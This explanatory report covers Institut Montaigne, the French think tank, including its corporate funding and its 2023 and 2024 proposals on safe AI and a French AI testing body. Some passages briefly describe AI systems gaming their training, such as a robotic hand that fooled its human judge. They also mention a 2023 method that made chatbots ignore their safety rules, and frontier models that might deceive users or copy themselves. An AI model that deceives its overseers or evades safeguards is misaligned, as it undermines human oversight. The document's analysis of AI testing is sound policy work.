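# Institut Montaigne's reports on AI strategy and the Paris AI Action Summit

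## What Institut Montaigne is and how it produces its AI proposals

Institut Montaigne is a French think tank, a private non-profit that studies public policy and proposes reforms. Claude Bébéar, the insurance executive who built AXA into a global company, founded it in Paris in 2000. Companies provide most of its money. Since April 2023 it has published a series of papers on artificial intelligence. In the first, it called for France to specialise in safe AI, and in the second, published in January 2024, for a public body to test AI models. Later papers covered digital infrastructure and how businesses use AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools). The series began before the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and continued after it.

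### The policy setting

The early papers are mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable of these at a given time. Much of the policy argument is about how to evaluate models and who should do it. Evaluation here means structured testing of what a model can do and how it fails.

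The main law in the field is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. It sets duties by level of risk, banning a few uses and putting strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models also have duties that were not in the 2021 proposal.

France has had a national AI strategy since March 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion up to 2022 and made research the priority. The second phase began in November 2021, received more money in 2023, and gave more weight to training and companies' use of AI. The government started the third phase in February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

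That summit was the third of its kind. Britain hosted the first, on the dangers of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a joint declaration. At about the same time, Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models, and governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. By the time of the Paris summit, testing by public bodies was an established idea abroad, and France was deciding what its own version should look like.

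### Members, money and leadership

Sixteen companies joined Bébéar at the start. In its review of 2023, Institut Montaigne reported 200 member companies, a budget of €7 million, 40 full-time staff and 30 non-resident experts. That is large for France. *Think tanks*, a critical study by the Observatoire des multinationales, a watchdog on big companies, put the 2021 budget at €7.53 million, the highest among the ten think tanks it examined, though one kept its budget secret.

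Companies pay a fixed annual fee based on their turnover. *Membership*, Institut Montaigne's web page for prospective members, lists a fee of €21,000 for companies with turnover below €150 million, €37,000 for those up to €760 million and €68,000 above that. French tax law lets a company deduct 60 per cent of the payment from its corporate tax, so a member paying €68,000 recovers €40,800. As of April 2026, the page still put the institute's membership at more than 200, including individual donors, and listed about 160 organisations by name.

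Henri de Castries, a former head of AXA, became chairman in 2015. Institut Montaigne (2022) announced on 27 February of that year that Laurent Bigorgne, director since 2011, had resigned, which left the post suddenly open. Castries wanted a replacement with strong business experience. The 2023 review lists the managing director as Marie-Pierre de Bailliencourt, who had held senior posts at the consultancy McKinsey, the software company Dassault Systèmes and the shipbuilder Naval Group, among others. The institute seems to have recovered slowly. Lanez (2025), in *La convalescence sans fin de l'Institut Montaigne* in the weekly L'Express, described fading visibility, a run of departures and papers turned back, and reported complaints that the managing director was too cautious. The AI papers of 2023 to 2025 come from this period, when the institute had less public attention than under Bigorgne.

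### From topic to published proposal

Some topics start in "watch groups", standing discussion groups that staff run with people from companies, public service and research. There were seven in 2023, including one on the "technological future". Meetings are informal and confidential, and the institute uses them to reach broad recommendations and find narrower questions for study. Membership also gives companies a place in working groups, so they can take part well before a text exists. Institut Montaigne's *Charte éthique* (2023), its code of ethics, gives the final say over the programme to the institute's governing bodies alone.

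Authors then consult experts. The institute counted 518 of them in 2023 for 30 studies and reports, or about 17 each, but the number varies widely. A single report on security in West Africa drew on 80 interviews. The Observatoire des multinationales notes that the institute interviewed Pascal Lamy, a former European trade commissioner, for a note on farming in October 2021. Lamy was also European president of Brunswick, a lobbying agency whose clients included the pesticide maker Bayer, and the note did not mention the Bayer connection. Brunswick is itself a member of the institute. The list of people consulted for an AI paper likewise gives readers limited information about who was paying them.

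The institute publishes the text under the author's name after review. Its own documents differ on how strict that review is. According to the institute's 2023 review, publications go through committees "both internal and external". According to its charter, staff reread everything outside contributors write, but an external committee sees a text only in some cases, depending on the nature and complexity of the subject.

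A publication's format affects how much evidence to expect. A report is a broad analysis that looks for long-term solutions. An action note (*note d'action*, or "policy paper" in the institute's English) takes a single issue and gives operational recommendations to public and private decision-makers. The AI proposals of April 2023 and January 2024 both came out as notes. A note suits a fast-moving subject but leaves less room for costing a measure or comparing it with alternatives. In *Un think tank dans son art du lobbying et de la prescription*, a case study of the institute's campaign for the mutual-company model, Desmoulins and Seignobos treat both notes and reports as strategic writing meant to prefigure laws.

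The institute plans its releases carefully. On 6 May 2020 it published nine proposals on working time during the pandemic. The business daily Les Échos ran the note as an exclusive on its website at six in the morning and on its front page. The news agency AFP sent a dispatch shortly before 12:30, and within five hours at least 15 newspapers had covered the proposals. The institute also reaches officials directly. Members of the European Parliament's delegation for India received an institute study on the EU–India trade talks. In 2019 and 2020, Macron twice invited the heads of several think tanks, including Institut Montaigne's, to the Élysée for two-hour meetings on reorganising the state.

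The institute's director boasted in 2012 that parliament had debated half of the 696 proposals in the institute's first 70 publications and had passed a quarter into law. That count does not separate ideas the institute put on the agenda from those already on their way, and its best-known claim about AI has the same problem. In the 2023 review, a passage signed by the AI specialist Milo Rignell credits the April 2023 note with key recommendations in the AI Act, particularly on high-risk systems, and dates the Act's adoption to the summer of 2023. But the European Parliament only settled its negotiating position that summer, and the high-risk category had been in the Commission's text since April 2021, two years before the note.

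### The people behind the AI papers

Rignell is the central figure in the early work. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, co-founded an online education company in 2015 and joined the institute in 2018 as chief of staff to the director, according to his Institut Montaigne profile page, *Milo Rignell*. He then became head of innovation, testing the institute's proposals in practice, and from 2022 led its work on digital policy and emerging technologies. By the time of the 2023 review he was a non-resident fellow. The review also lists Charleyne Biondi as senior fellow for digital policy. The permanent staff then included Tom David, a policy officer for technological foresight, and Louise Frion, a project manager for new technology. The group is small for such a large subject, which partly explains the reliance on outside experts.

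Before the 2023 note, the institute's work on AI was mostly about public understanding and trust. As head of innovation, Rignell worked on Destination AI, an online course in AI literacy for the general public. In 2020 the institute published a report on algorithmic bias, the tendency of some automated systems to treat groups of people unfairly. In 2021 Rignell published articles such as "The EU Must Do More to Foster Trust in AI". The April 2023 note introduced safety in the later sense of concern about what the most capable models might do.

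### Corporate funding and the lobbying register

Critics argue that because large companies fund and govern the institute, its agenda will reflect their interests. The Observatoire, which makes this case at length, found that all 14 board members worked for large companies or advised them, and that eight had also spent part of their careers in the senior civil service or other public institutions. It quotes the institute's honorary president, Bernard de La Rochefoucauld, who said in 2011 that there was no question of denying that a think tank lobbies, and that member companies probably hoped for a better business climate if politicians took up its ideas. The Observatoire adds that the public pays for much of this influence, since companies recover 60 per cent of their fees through tax relief.

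Its main argument concerns selection, meaning which questions reach the newspapers and which options nobody proposes, rather than bought conclusions. It acknowledges that Institut Montaigne forbids companies to fund individual studies, and it does not judge the quality of think tanks' work in general. Its examples are nuclear power, free trade and the rights of platform workers, not AI, and several of its most damaging quotations predate the AI papers by more than ten years.

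The institute replies that it represents no private economic interest. Its charter rules out commissioned work and caps any one company's contribution at 1.2 per cent of the budget. Contributors must declare their other affiliations every year, and staff must report possible conflicts of interest to management, which informs the board.

The highest fee on the scale is €68,000, just under 1 per cent of a €7 million budget and below the cap of €84,000, so no single member could do much harm by leaving. But the cap protects against dependence on one company, and the Observatoire is complaining about what some 200 companies have in common. The board is the more relevant safeguard for that complaint, since it is responsible for the editorial line and the integrity of the research, but company executives dominate it.

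The dispute reached France's highest administrative court through a case about the lobbying register. The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which keeps the register, wrote to the institute three times in 2022 and early 2023 asking it to sign up, and sent a formal notice of breaches in April 2023. The institute sued. It argued that registration would be costly, damage its independence and expose its sources, that it defended no particular interest, and that it did not mainly or regularly seek to influence public decisions. That last argument fits poorly with the 2023 review, which covers the AI Act under the heading "Institut Montaigne Shapes European Legislation".

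In *Institut Montaigne* (14 October 2024), the Conseil d'État held that a think tank is not a lobbyist merely because it regularly contacts officials to present findings or promote reforms. It is a lobbyist if its funding, its governance and the way it conducts its studies show that it is defending an interest, and if it also tries to influence decisions as a main or regular activity. The court struck down the HATVP's guidelines, which had considered only the contacts. But it dismissed the challenge to the letters and the notice as premature, and did not decide whether Institut Montaigne is a lobbyist.

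Transparency International France's *Proposition de question écrite* (2025), a draft question for parliament, objected that the court had departed from the established reading of the rules, and criticised the decree behind them. According to the law firm CMS's *La représentation d'intérêts en France*, the HATVP has since changed its approach to think tanks and must now assess them case by case. An organisation on the French register must report every year which decisions it tried to influence, which officials it contacted and what it spent. The institute is on the EU's equivalent register, but at the time of the Observatoire's study it was not on the French one, where contacts with officials about a French testing body for AI would be reported.

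Several members have a direct stake in AI policy. The 2026 list includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Meta. Meta was not on the list in the 2023 review. If all five pay the top rate, they contribute €340,000 a year, a little under 5 per cent of the 2023 budget. Capgemini and Dassault Systèmes, which sell software and digital services, each had an executive or chairman on the board in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, the leading French model developer, are not on the 2026 list.

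These companies have different interests. A public body that tests general-purpose models would examine Google's and Meta's products and protect customers such as the banks and insurers on the list. A push for European infrastructure could take business from Amazon and Microsoft and bring some to Orange. But help for firms that adopt AI agents benefits nearly every fee-paying member, especially the consultancies. Corporate funding is therefore a poor way to predict the institute's position on testing, but it gives more reason to be suspicious of proposals that would create demand for what its members sell.

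## The 2023 proposal to make safe AI a French speciality

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Institut Montaigne published Milo Rignell's action note *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI*, which set out a plan for France to specialise in AI that people can rely on. The note defines safe and trustworthy AI as AI that endangers neither people's safety nor their fundamental rights, and that acts for the good of its user and of society. This broad definition covers both aircraft software and the political opinions a chatbot expresses, which have quite different business cases.

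### The case for competing on safety

Rignell begins his argument with security, comparing general-purpose AI to atomic physics in the twentieth century because both have civilian and military uses. He argues that AI is easier to misuse because turning a drug-discovery system to the search for lethal molecules is far cheaper than diverting a uranium enrichment plant.

Machine learning systems also fail in ways that other software doesn't, because they learn statistical patterns from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Rignell's main illustration is a program for diagnosing tumours. Its developers trained it on labelled images, and those of malignant tumours more often included a ruler to measure the tumour, so the program learned to look for the ruler.

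Following the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, Rignell sorts such failures into three problems:

- **Robustness** means that a system works reliably even in unfamiliar situations. The tumour program lacks it. In a clinic that takes its pictures without rulers, it could pass a cancer as harmless.
- **Explainability and transparency** let a human operator understand how a system behaves and check that it works as it should. With more of both, someone would have noticed the ruler sooner.
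- **Specification of objectives** means giving a system a goal that matches what its designers want. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a robotic hand was supposed to grasp a ball and earned its reward from human feedback. It learned to place itself between the ball and the person judging it, which looked like success.

Rignell adds that making models larger does not reliably solve these problems, and cites a 2021 test in which bigger language models were no more truthful than small ones. This matters to his case because, if size alone made models safe, the richest companies would lead on safety too.

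He then discusses how developers give AI systems values. They were training chatbots on human preferences, taken either from the ratings of paid workers or from a list of principles written by the company. Another method infers preferences by watching an expert at work. Each method requires developers to choose whose preferences count and how to combine them. Rignell compares this to choosing a voting system, since Germany and Britain turn votes into seats in very different ways and have different politics as a result. He concludes that the public has a stake in the choice and should not leave it to a few laboratories.

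Private investment in AI in 2021 was $52.9 billion in the United States, $17.2 billion in China and $6.4 billion in the European Union. Rignell thought Europe could not close that gap without a speciality. He called safety its best way to stand out because Europe had engineers used to proving that aircraft and nuclear plants are safe, it was about to pass a law that would make safety compulsory, and nobody had solved the problem yet.

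### The ten recommendations

The first six recommendations concern research and training, and the other four concern regulation.

| Measure | Who would act | Cost given | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Appeal to foreign researchers | The highest level of government | None | Leading AI researchers move to France |
| 2. Research programme modelled on DARPA | A new public-private body | Up to €100 million at first | One or two companies with leading safe models |
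| 3. Research hub on human preferences | An established research institute | €50–100 million | A new field with France at its centre |
| 4. European project | The EU and member states | About €1 billion | Long-term research and looser state-aid rules |
| 5. Two benchmarks | Not specified | €1 million | Standard measures of ability and trustworthiness |
| 6. Safety module in publicly funded AI courses | The state, with a research institute | No new money | A pool of trained people |
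| 7. General-purpose AI in the AI Act | France and the EU | None | Binding rules, then adoption abroad |
| 8. Mock audit | The future French AI regulator | None | Auditors and companies ready for the Act |
| 9. Test environment ("sandbox") | The regulator and the national metrology laboratory | None | Checks on new systems before release |
| 10. Incident database | The regulator | None | Shared knowledge of failures |

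The French measures with a stated cost add up to between €151 million and €201 million. The largest is a research programme on general-purpose models. Rignell wanted it to be a second "Great Challenge", after an existing French programme on trustworthy AI that Rignell likens to those of DARPA, the American defence agency known for backing risky technology. The first dealt with AI in critical systems such as aircraft and had nearly €100 million of public money, about €45 million of it for Confiance.ai, a group of some 40 companies, start-ups and research centres. The new programme would become a public interest grouping, a legal form that lets public and private partners pool staff and money. Its managers would be free of political interference, and its selectors would ignore nationality.

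The €100 million budget does not fit the programme's goal, which Rignell expected to be one or two companies able to compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. His appendix reports that Anthropic had attracted more than $700 million in under a year. The €100 million was only a start, and the managers could look for private and philanthropic money, but the note does not estimate the full cost. The pitch to researchers is also awkward, because recommendation 1 promises them that France will not push raw performance beyond the state of the art, while recommendation 2 depends on companies that keep up with it.

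The preferences hub is a better match for its budget. Rignell saw computer scientists building methods such as learning from human ratings with little help from economics, philosophy or psychology, and scholars in those fields working without considering what a machine could use. A hub at the École normale supérieure, for example, could bring them together for roughly the price of France's existing AI research programme, which had €73 million over five years. The work is technical as well as ethical because a system that learns from human approval can learn to win it by deception, as in the robotic hand example.

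For the European project, Institut Montaigne offers two instruments that do different things. An EU "flagship" brings in around €1 billion over about ten years. An Important Project of Common European Interest mainly allows governments to spend their own money with fewer state-aid restrictions. The case for something larger was good. The EU's two research networks on trustworthy AI had €12 million each over four years and more than 50 partners each, which works out at less than €60,000 per partner per year. (The note also puts a related public-private partnership at "2.6 trillion euros", evidently a slip for billion.)

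One of the two benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, would measure general ability and help regulators decide whether a system counts as "general-purpose" in law. The other would measure trustworthiness and guide research. Rignell suggests basing the second on tests from Berkeley that score the moral conduct of AI systems in text adventure games. A million euros seems low for this, because models quickly reach the top of most benchmarks, as Rignell notes, and a test with legal consequences would need constant renewal. Good conduct in a game is also weak evidence of reliability in a hospital.

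The mock audit was the most practical idea. Under the draft AI Act, companies selling high-risk systems would have to show that they met the rules, in some cases through an outside body and in others by assessing themselves. Few people knew how to do such audits, and the technical standards were not ready. Rignell proposed a trial run with volunteer companies and no penalties, so that auditors could be blunt, and the lessons would then be published. The trial would also have exposed a legal conflict early, because checking a system for discrimination can require personal data that privacy law restricts. The proposal favours some of the institute's funders. Mazars and PwC, which the note names as auditors that would need new skills, were both members, and Rignell consulted a Mazars partner. The volunteers would probably also be among the better-prepared companies.

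### Weak points in the strategy

Rignell's evidence that customers will pay for safety is strongest for physical machines. An aircraft maker cannot use AI in the cockpit without knowing how it will behave, and he cites an estimate that only 10 to 15 per cent of industrial companies had managed to use AI at scale. But most of his recommendations concern general-purpose models, and he concedes that safe versions of these are "naturally disadvantaged" because they cost more and take longer to develop.

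European law was supposed to protect careful French companies from being undercut by imposing the cost of safety on every competitor. But it would also make safety a condition of entering the market, so a French product would no longer stand out if OpenAI and Google met the same standard. France would gain only if its companies could comply sooner or more cheaply. Rignell's best reason to expect this is that Confiance.ai was building shared tools, but these were for critical industrial systems, and he puts such tools and platforms at 1.9 per cent of the market.

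It is also doubtful that a country can lead on safety without frontier models. Rignell thought that Europe's lack of data and computing power would probably be less of a handicap in safety research. He gave no evidence for this, and other parts of the note suggest the opposite. He wrote that new abilities can appear suddenly when a model passes a certain size, and that the academic share of the largest experiments had fallen from 60 per cent to almost nothing. Researchers cannot study a failure that appears only in models they have no access to. Some useful work doesn't need that access, including mathematical proofs about smaller systems and the theory of how to combine preferences. For the rest, France would have to build large models or ask for access, and Rignell listed OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as possible partners for the hub.

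Rignell's third assumption was that the AI Act would spread abroad as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had done. Companies could apply European rules everywhere to avoid making several versions of a product, or other governments could copy the law. Companies are less likely to apply the rules everywhere for online services, which they can hold back from one region. Google did this with its chatbot Bard, which reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American and British launch. As for other governments copying the law, his appendix shows that China already regulated recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content in its own way, and that the United States relied on voluntary guidance.

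### France's position on the AI Act

In Recommendation 7, Rignell asked France to defend a position he regarded as French. He credited the French presidency of the EU Council in 2022 with bringing general-purpose AI into the draft Act. Slovenia's presidency had already added an article on it in November 2021, largely to exempt developers, and the French text then proposed duties for them. Rignell wanted tests to identify general-purpose systems, which would then have to meet the obligations for high-risk systems as far as possible, whatever their intended use. Developers would also have to report high-risk uses they discovered after release.

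By November 2023 the French government had taken nearly the opposite position. In a joint paper with Germany and Italy, it opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which developers build general-purpose systems. The three governments preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued that the danger comes from how people use AI and not from the underlying technology, according to TechInformed, citing Reuters. Developers would publish technical data sheets with the intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first.

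The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a U-turn and attributed it to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral AI, a French company with a lot to lose, was founded in the month the note came out. In June 2023 it raised €105 million, slightly more than Rignell's whole research programme would have received at first. Rignell had expected rules on models to give France an advantage, but a government hoping for a French rival to OpenAI now had a reason to see them as a burden on French companies.

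The European Commission offered a weaker compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets binding rules for the models themselves. Developers must document a general-purpose model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the models against attack and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

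These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the adopted text the European Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. BABL AI, an AI audit company, says in an update to its *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* that the rules are enforceable and carry penalties, and that codes of conduct are encouraged in addition.

The EU agreed on binding rules, as Rignell had wanted, instead of the self-regulation France had sought. But the rules used a threshold based on computing power, while he had proposed tests of general ability. The note may have had little influence on the outcome, since the European Parliament had backed duties for foundation models in June 2023 and defended them in the negotiations.

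### The AI Commission's rival plan

Meanwhile, the French government had asked its own commission for a strategy. The commission began work in September 2023, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot. Rignell had consulted Bouverot and another member, Isabelle Ryl, for his note. The commission also included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, though all members served in a personal capacity.

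The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), published that March, makes 25 recommendations that would cost about €5 billion a year for five years. The largest items are €7.7 billion for a European semiconductor industry, €5.5 billion for digital public services and €3.6 billion for investment in companies. The commission agreed with Rignell that France should look for a comparative advantage instead of chasing every advance, and suggested AI that uses less energy.

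They did see some commercial value in safety. They argued that sellers could use independent evaluations to stand out, and that many markets might stay closed to AI without recognised standards. But they set aside only €15 million for evaluation, about one in every 1,800 euros of the plan. They also rejected a single French "AI Safety Office", because every sector's regulator would need to learn about AI. Two months earlier, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* had called for a single authority.

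The Commission and Rignell disagreed more deeply about how dangerous AI is. The Commission dismissed "horror scenarios" and wrote that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". Someone concerned about safety would reply that few people were worried about the systems of March 2024. Rignell was worried about more capable and autonomous successors, and his appendix cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction. The Commission itself expected rapid progress, including models better able to reason, so €15 million over five years to find out what such models can do looks very small, even if 5 per cent is far too high. The Commission's best defence is that France's weak technology industry was a more certain problem, and that a country with no models of its own has little say in how others build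 theirs.

Actual spending was far below the Commission's plan. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, puts the cost of the national AI strategy at €2.4 billion, about half of what the Commission wanted to spend in a single year. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reports in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state planned €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced, and had spent only 35 per cent of it by the end of June 2025. Officials also moved money to generative AI after ChatGPT surprised them.

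The auditors found significant progress on trustworthy AI, but it is hard to credit this to the note, because the government had announced this phase of the strategy and launched the Great Challenge before the note came out. The auditors were more critical of training. France was still behind in adapting its courses to AI, and Recommendation 6 was meant to spread knowledge of safety through those courses. The number of generative model developers in France grew from one at the start of 2023 to about ten within months, but they formed a broad industry without the speciality in safety that Rignell had proposed.

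## The 2024 proposal for a French authority to test AI models

The first note dealt with what France should specialise in. Nine months later, Rignell took up the question of which public body should check the most capable models. He asked the government to open an AI evaluation centre in the first half of 2024 and later turn it into an independent authority. He thought France was already late, since Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced testing bodies at the end of 2023 and Paris was about to host the next major world summit on AI.

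### Why testing comes first

Rignell had already made a case for AI testing in a summer 2023 essay, *The Balancing Act Between Technological Advancement and Global Governance*. He wrote that governments faced a "trilemma" in trying to stay at the front of a strategic technology, lead in writing the world's rules for it, and guard against systems whose behaviour nobody could yet evaluate. He considered the French government's €40 million investment in shared tools for generative AI necessary but defensive, because France had little chance of catching the American leaders. He saw a better opportunity in testing. France already had specialists at its national metrology and testing laboratory, the LNE, and the AI Act would create demand for their work.

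He also saw "unanimous consensus" on the need for common safety standards, which overstated the agreement. Governments used the same words, such as robustness and transparency, but they had not agreed on the harder question of how unreliable a model may be before someone keeps it off the market.

In the January 2024 note, Institut Montaigne gave two reasons to start with testing. In countries with few binding rules, such as Britain and the United States, test results let the government spot an unacceptable risk and step in. In the EU, which has binding rules, they show lawmakers when the technology has advanced beyond those rules. A government could therefore begin testing before settling the debate over regulation. Rignell also hoped that tests would calm the race between developers. No company wants to spend time on safety checks while its rivals skip them, but a developer that expects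 several governments to examine a model before release will build it more carefully.

The first reason is incomplete because a test can show officials that a model is dangerous but does not give them the legal power to act.

### Two kinds of risk, and a quarrel about them

Rignell divides the risks into societal and security risks. The societal risks, most of them already visible, were discrimination, false information, energy use, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. When asked for a program to identify good scientists, an early version of ChatGPT wrote one that selected white men. An American lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

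The security risks concern more capable systems that might come soon. Rignell lists models that could help design weapons, break into computers and spread between them, improve themselves, or deceive people. He finds these risks worrying because such skills were growing quickly and the safeguards were poor. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a method for producing strings of characters that made nearly all the large chatbots ignore their safety rules.

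People who worried about one kind of risk often saw the other as a distraction. Rignell traces this to two disagreements. One is about timing, as some thought that systems more capable than humans might arrive within two to ten years, while others thought they were decades away or would be harmless. The other is moral, about how much weight to give future generations relative to people alive now. He also explains the role of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and whose thinkers were early to worry about catastrophic AI. Another group cared mainly about which country or company would lead. Suspicion about motives deepened the division, as critics accused the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of playing up the risk of catastrophe to get rules that only large companies could afford, or to persuade governments that only the companies could regulate themselves.

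Rignell calls all these concerns legitimate and wants policy to answer each of them. That is fair, but a testing body with a limited budget still has to choose. The method he borrows from industry shows the difficulty. Engineers in aviation and medicine use failure mode analysis (AMDEC in French), in which a team lists the ways a product can fail and scores each one:

criticality = frequency × severity × detection

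A higher detection score means that the failure is harder to notice. The team sets a threshold beforehand and must reduce any risk that scores above it. In an invented example with scores out of ten, the risk that a chatbot often gives slightly biased answers scores 90 (9 × 2 × 5), and so does the risk that it very rarely helps someone make a biological weapon (1 × 10 × 9). Much of the dispute in 2023 was about whether two such risks should count equally. Rignell acknowledges that nobody had a systematic method for scoring general-purpose models, which have too many uses to list.

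### The centre and the authority

The centre would not be a new institution. Institut Montaigne wanted to place it inside an existing one and suggested the LNE, which had about 15 people working on AI evaluation. Researchers from Inria (the national computer science institute), the research agency CNRS and the atomic energy commission CEA would support them. The centre would have three missions:

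- **Testing frontier models.** It would use the early access that companies had promised to a group of governments at Bletchley Park, share findings with foreign safety institutes and brief the French security services.
- **Coordinating French work on technical standards.** Companies would follow these standards to comply with the AI Act, and experts were to write most of them in 2024.
- **Helping AI companies to comply.** The centre would run a regulatory sandbox, as in the 2023 note, develop testing tools and bring in private auditors, perhaps with a quality label.

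Rignell asked for at least ten full-time posts to help companies and 40 to 50 for testing, but gave no budget. Assuming a full cost of €100,000 per post, 60 people would cost €6 million a year before any spending on computing power. That is half of the LNE's whole budget as he reports it (€12 million in 2023), and a small fraction of the £100 million a year he reports for the British institute. The new staff would also be three to four times as numerous as the LNE's existing AI team, and people qualified for this work could earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

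Parliament would then turn the centre into an independent administrative authority, the French legal form for regulators outside a minister's control. The authority would keep the centre's staff, money and missions, and would also supervise general-purpose AI directly and help other regulators with specialised systems. Rignell insists on independence because a government that wants its country to stay at the forefront of AI has an incentive to play down the risks and neglect testing. He therefore rejects the model of ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, which is attached to the government.

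The proposal uses nuclear safety as its example. France had a regulator, the ASN, with a budget of €68 million, and a separate expert institute, the IRSN, with €288 million. The proposal argues from this that most of the money should go to research and evaluation, but it would combine the experts and the regulator in one body. France merged the ASN and the IRSN in January 2025, after a long dispute over whether the experts would lose their independence.

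The bigger problem is that the same people would both advise and supervise companies. Rignell writes that help with compliance would give French companies a financial and regulatory advantage over large foreign ones. A tester who is supposed to help Mistral compete with Google will have trouble persuading Google that its bad result was fair. Rignell also suggests that the centre could sell evaluation services, as the LNE does, but this would make it depend on the companies whose products it judges. Like the mock audit of 2023, the plan would bring work to some of the institute's own members, in this case including the consultancies Wavestone and Accuracy.

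### What would happen to a dangerous model

Suppose an American company plans to release a new frontier model in six weeks, and the French centre exists as Rignell designed it.

The centre asks the company for early access to its model. It has no legal right to this access and relies on the Bletchley promise, which Institut Montaigne describes as an agreement between eight companies and ten countries. The promise was voluntary, so the company can refuse or offer a few days with a restricted version. If the company cooperates, the LNE's testers and the outside researchers try to get past the model's safeguards. They check whether it can write working code for cyberattacks, help with a chemical weapon, copy itself to other machines or deceive its users.

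If a model under test broke into a simulated hospital network without help, the centre would inform the company, the French security services and its foreign counterparts. The design includes no further steps. Rignell doesn't specify what counts as failing, although his summary of risk management begins with setting a threshold of unacceptable risk. He also doesn't explain whether the public would learn of the result or who could delay the release. Nothing in the design would legally stop the company from releasing the model on the planned day, though it might well fix the problem, because ignoring a government's warning would be embarrassing and could drive away customers.

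A statutory authority ought to do better, but Rignell gives it no power to demand access, impose fines or forbid a release. He also does not say who would sit on its board or who would appoint them. French law could have filled only some of these gaps, because the AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts, and the Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A national regulator concerned about a model has to ask the Commission to act. Even the Commission does not approve models before release, so it might step in only afterwards.

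Rignell described the AI Office's role in testing general-purpose models and wanted national expertise alongside it. That is a good argument for the centre, because Brussels needs capable testers in the member states and French security services need their own advice, but it is a much weaker argument for a French regulator of general-purpose AI.

### What France built

The government announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, a year after the note and ten days before the Paris summit. It resembles the centre much more than the authority.

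| | Proposed centre | Proposed authority | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First half of 2024 | After a vote in parliament | 31 January 2025 |
| Members | LNE as host, with Inria, CNRS and CEA researchers | The centre's staff | At launch: ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN |
| Supervision | Not stated | Independent of government | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's business directorate (DGE) |
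| Legal status | Part of an existing body | Independent administrative authority | No legal entity of its own |
| Staff and money | 50 to 60 posts, no budget | The centre's resources, no budget | No separate budget at launch |
| Work | Model tests, standards, help for companies | The same, plus supervision | National security risks, support for regulators, tests of performance and reliability |
| Power to compel | None stated | Supervision, without stated sanctions | None of its own |

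PEReN is a state team of data specialists who help regulators examine digital platforms. INESIA brings together existing bodies, as Rignell wanted, and avoids the delay of passing a law. But its supervision is almost the opposite of what he recommended. The SGDSN also oversees ANSSI, the agency whose status he had rejected as a model, and the DGE is responsible for promoting French business. Both are defensible as supervisors, because the SGDSN handles secrets about weapons and cyberattacks that an independent authority might struggle to obtain, and the DGE knows the companies. But if INESIA found a serious fault in a French model, it would report to officials who have reasons to want that model to succeed.

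INESIA does not regulate, which removes some of the conflict in Rignell's design. In September 2025, the government proposed dividing national enforcement of the AI Act among existing regulators, with the consumer protection agency coordinating and ANSSI and PEReN giving technical support. This agreed with the French AI Commission, which had rejected a single office in March 2024.

The national institute did not publish its first work until 7 December 2026, 22 months after the launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). Boursorama describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and seeking influence in AI safety instead, which is roughly the strategy Rignell proposed in 2023. Inria has also launched a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to *Lancement du programme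 Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), an item in the French scientific information bulletin LaLIST. The amount is close to the €15 million that the AI Commission had set aside for evaluation.

The evidence that Institut Montaigne influenced any of this is circumstantial. The government's launch announcement did not credit the note. Rignell had consulted the national coordinator for AI, an adviser at the Élysée, an official at the DGE and the deputy director of Inria's AI programme, so people close to the decision knew of the idea. They also had the British and American institutes as examples, and France was due to host a summit where it would have looked unprepared without a testing body.

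### The proposals of November 2026

The French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* on 9 November 2026, after Macron had brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which is close to Rignell's hope that governments could converge on testing. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, Macron said participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models.

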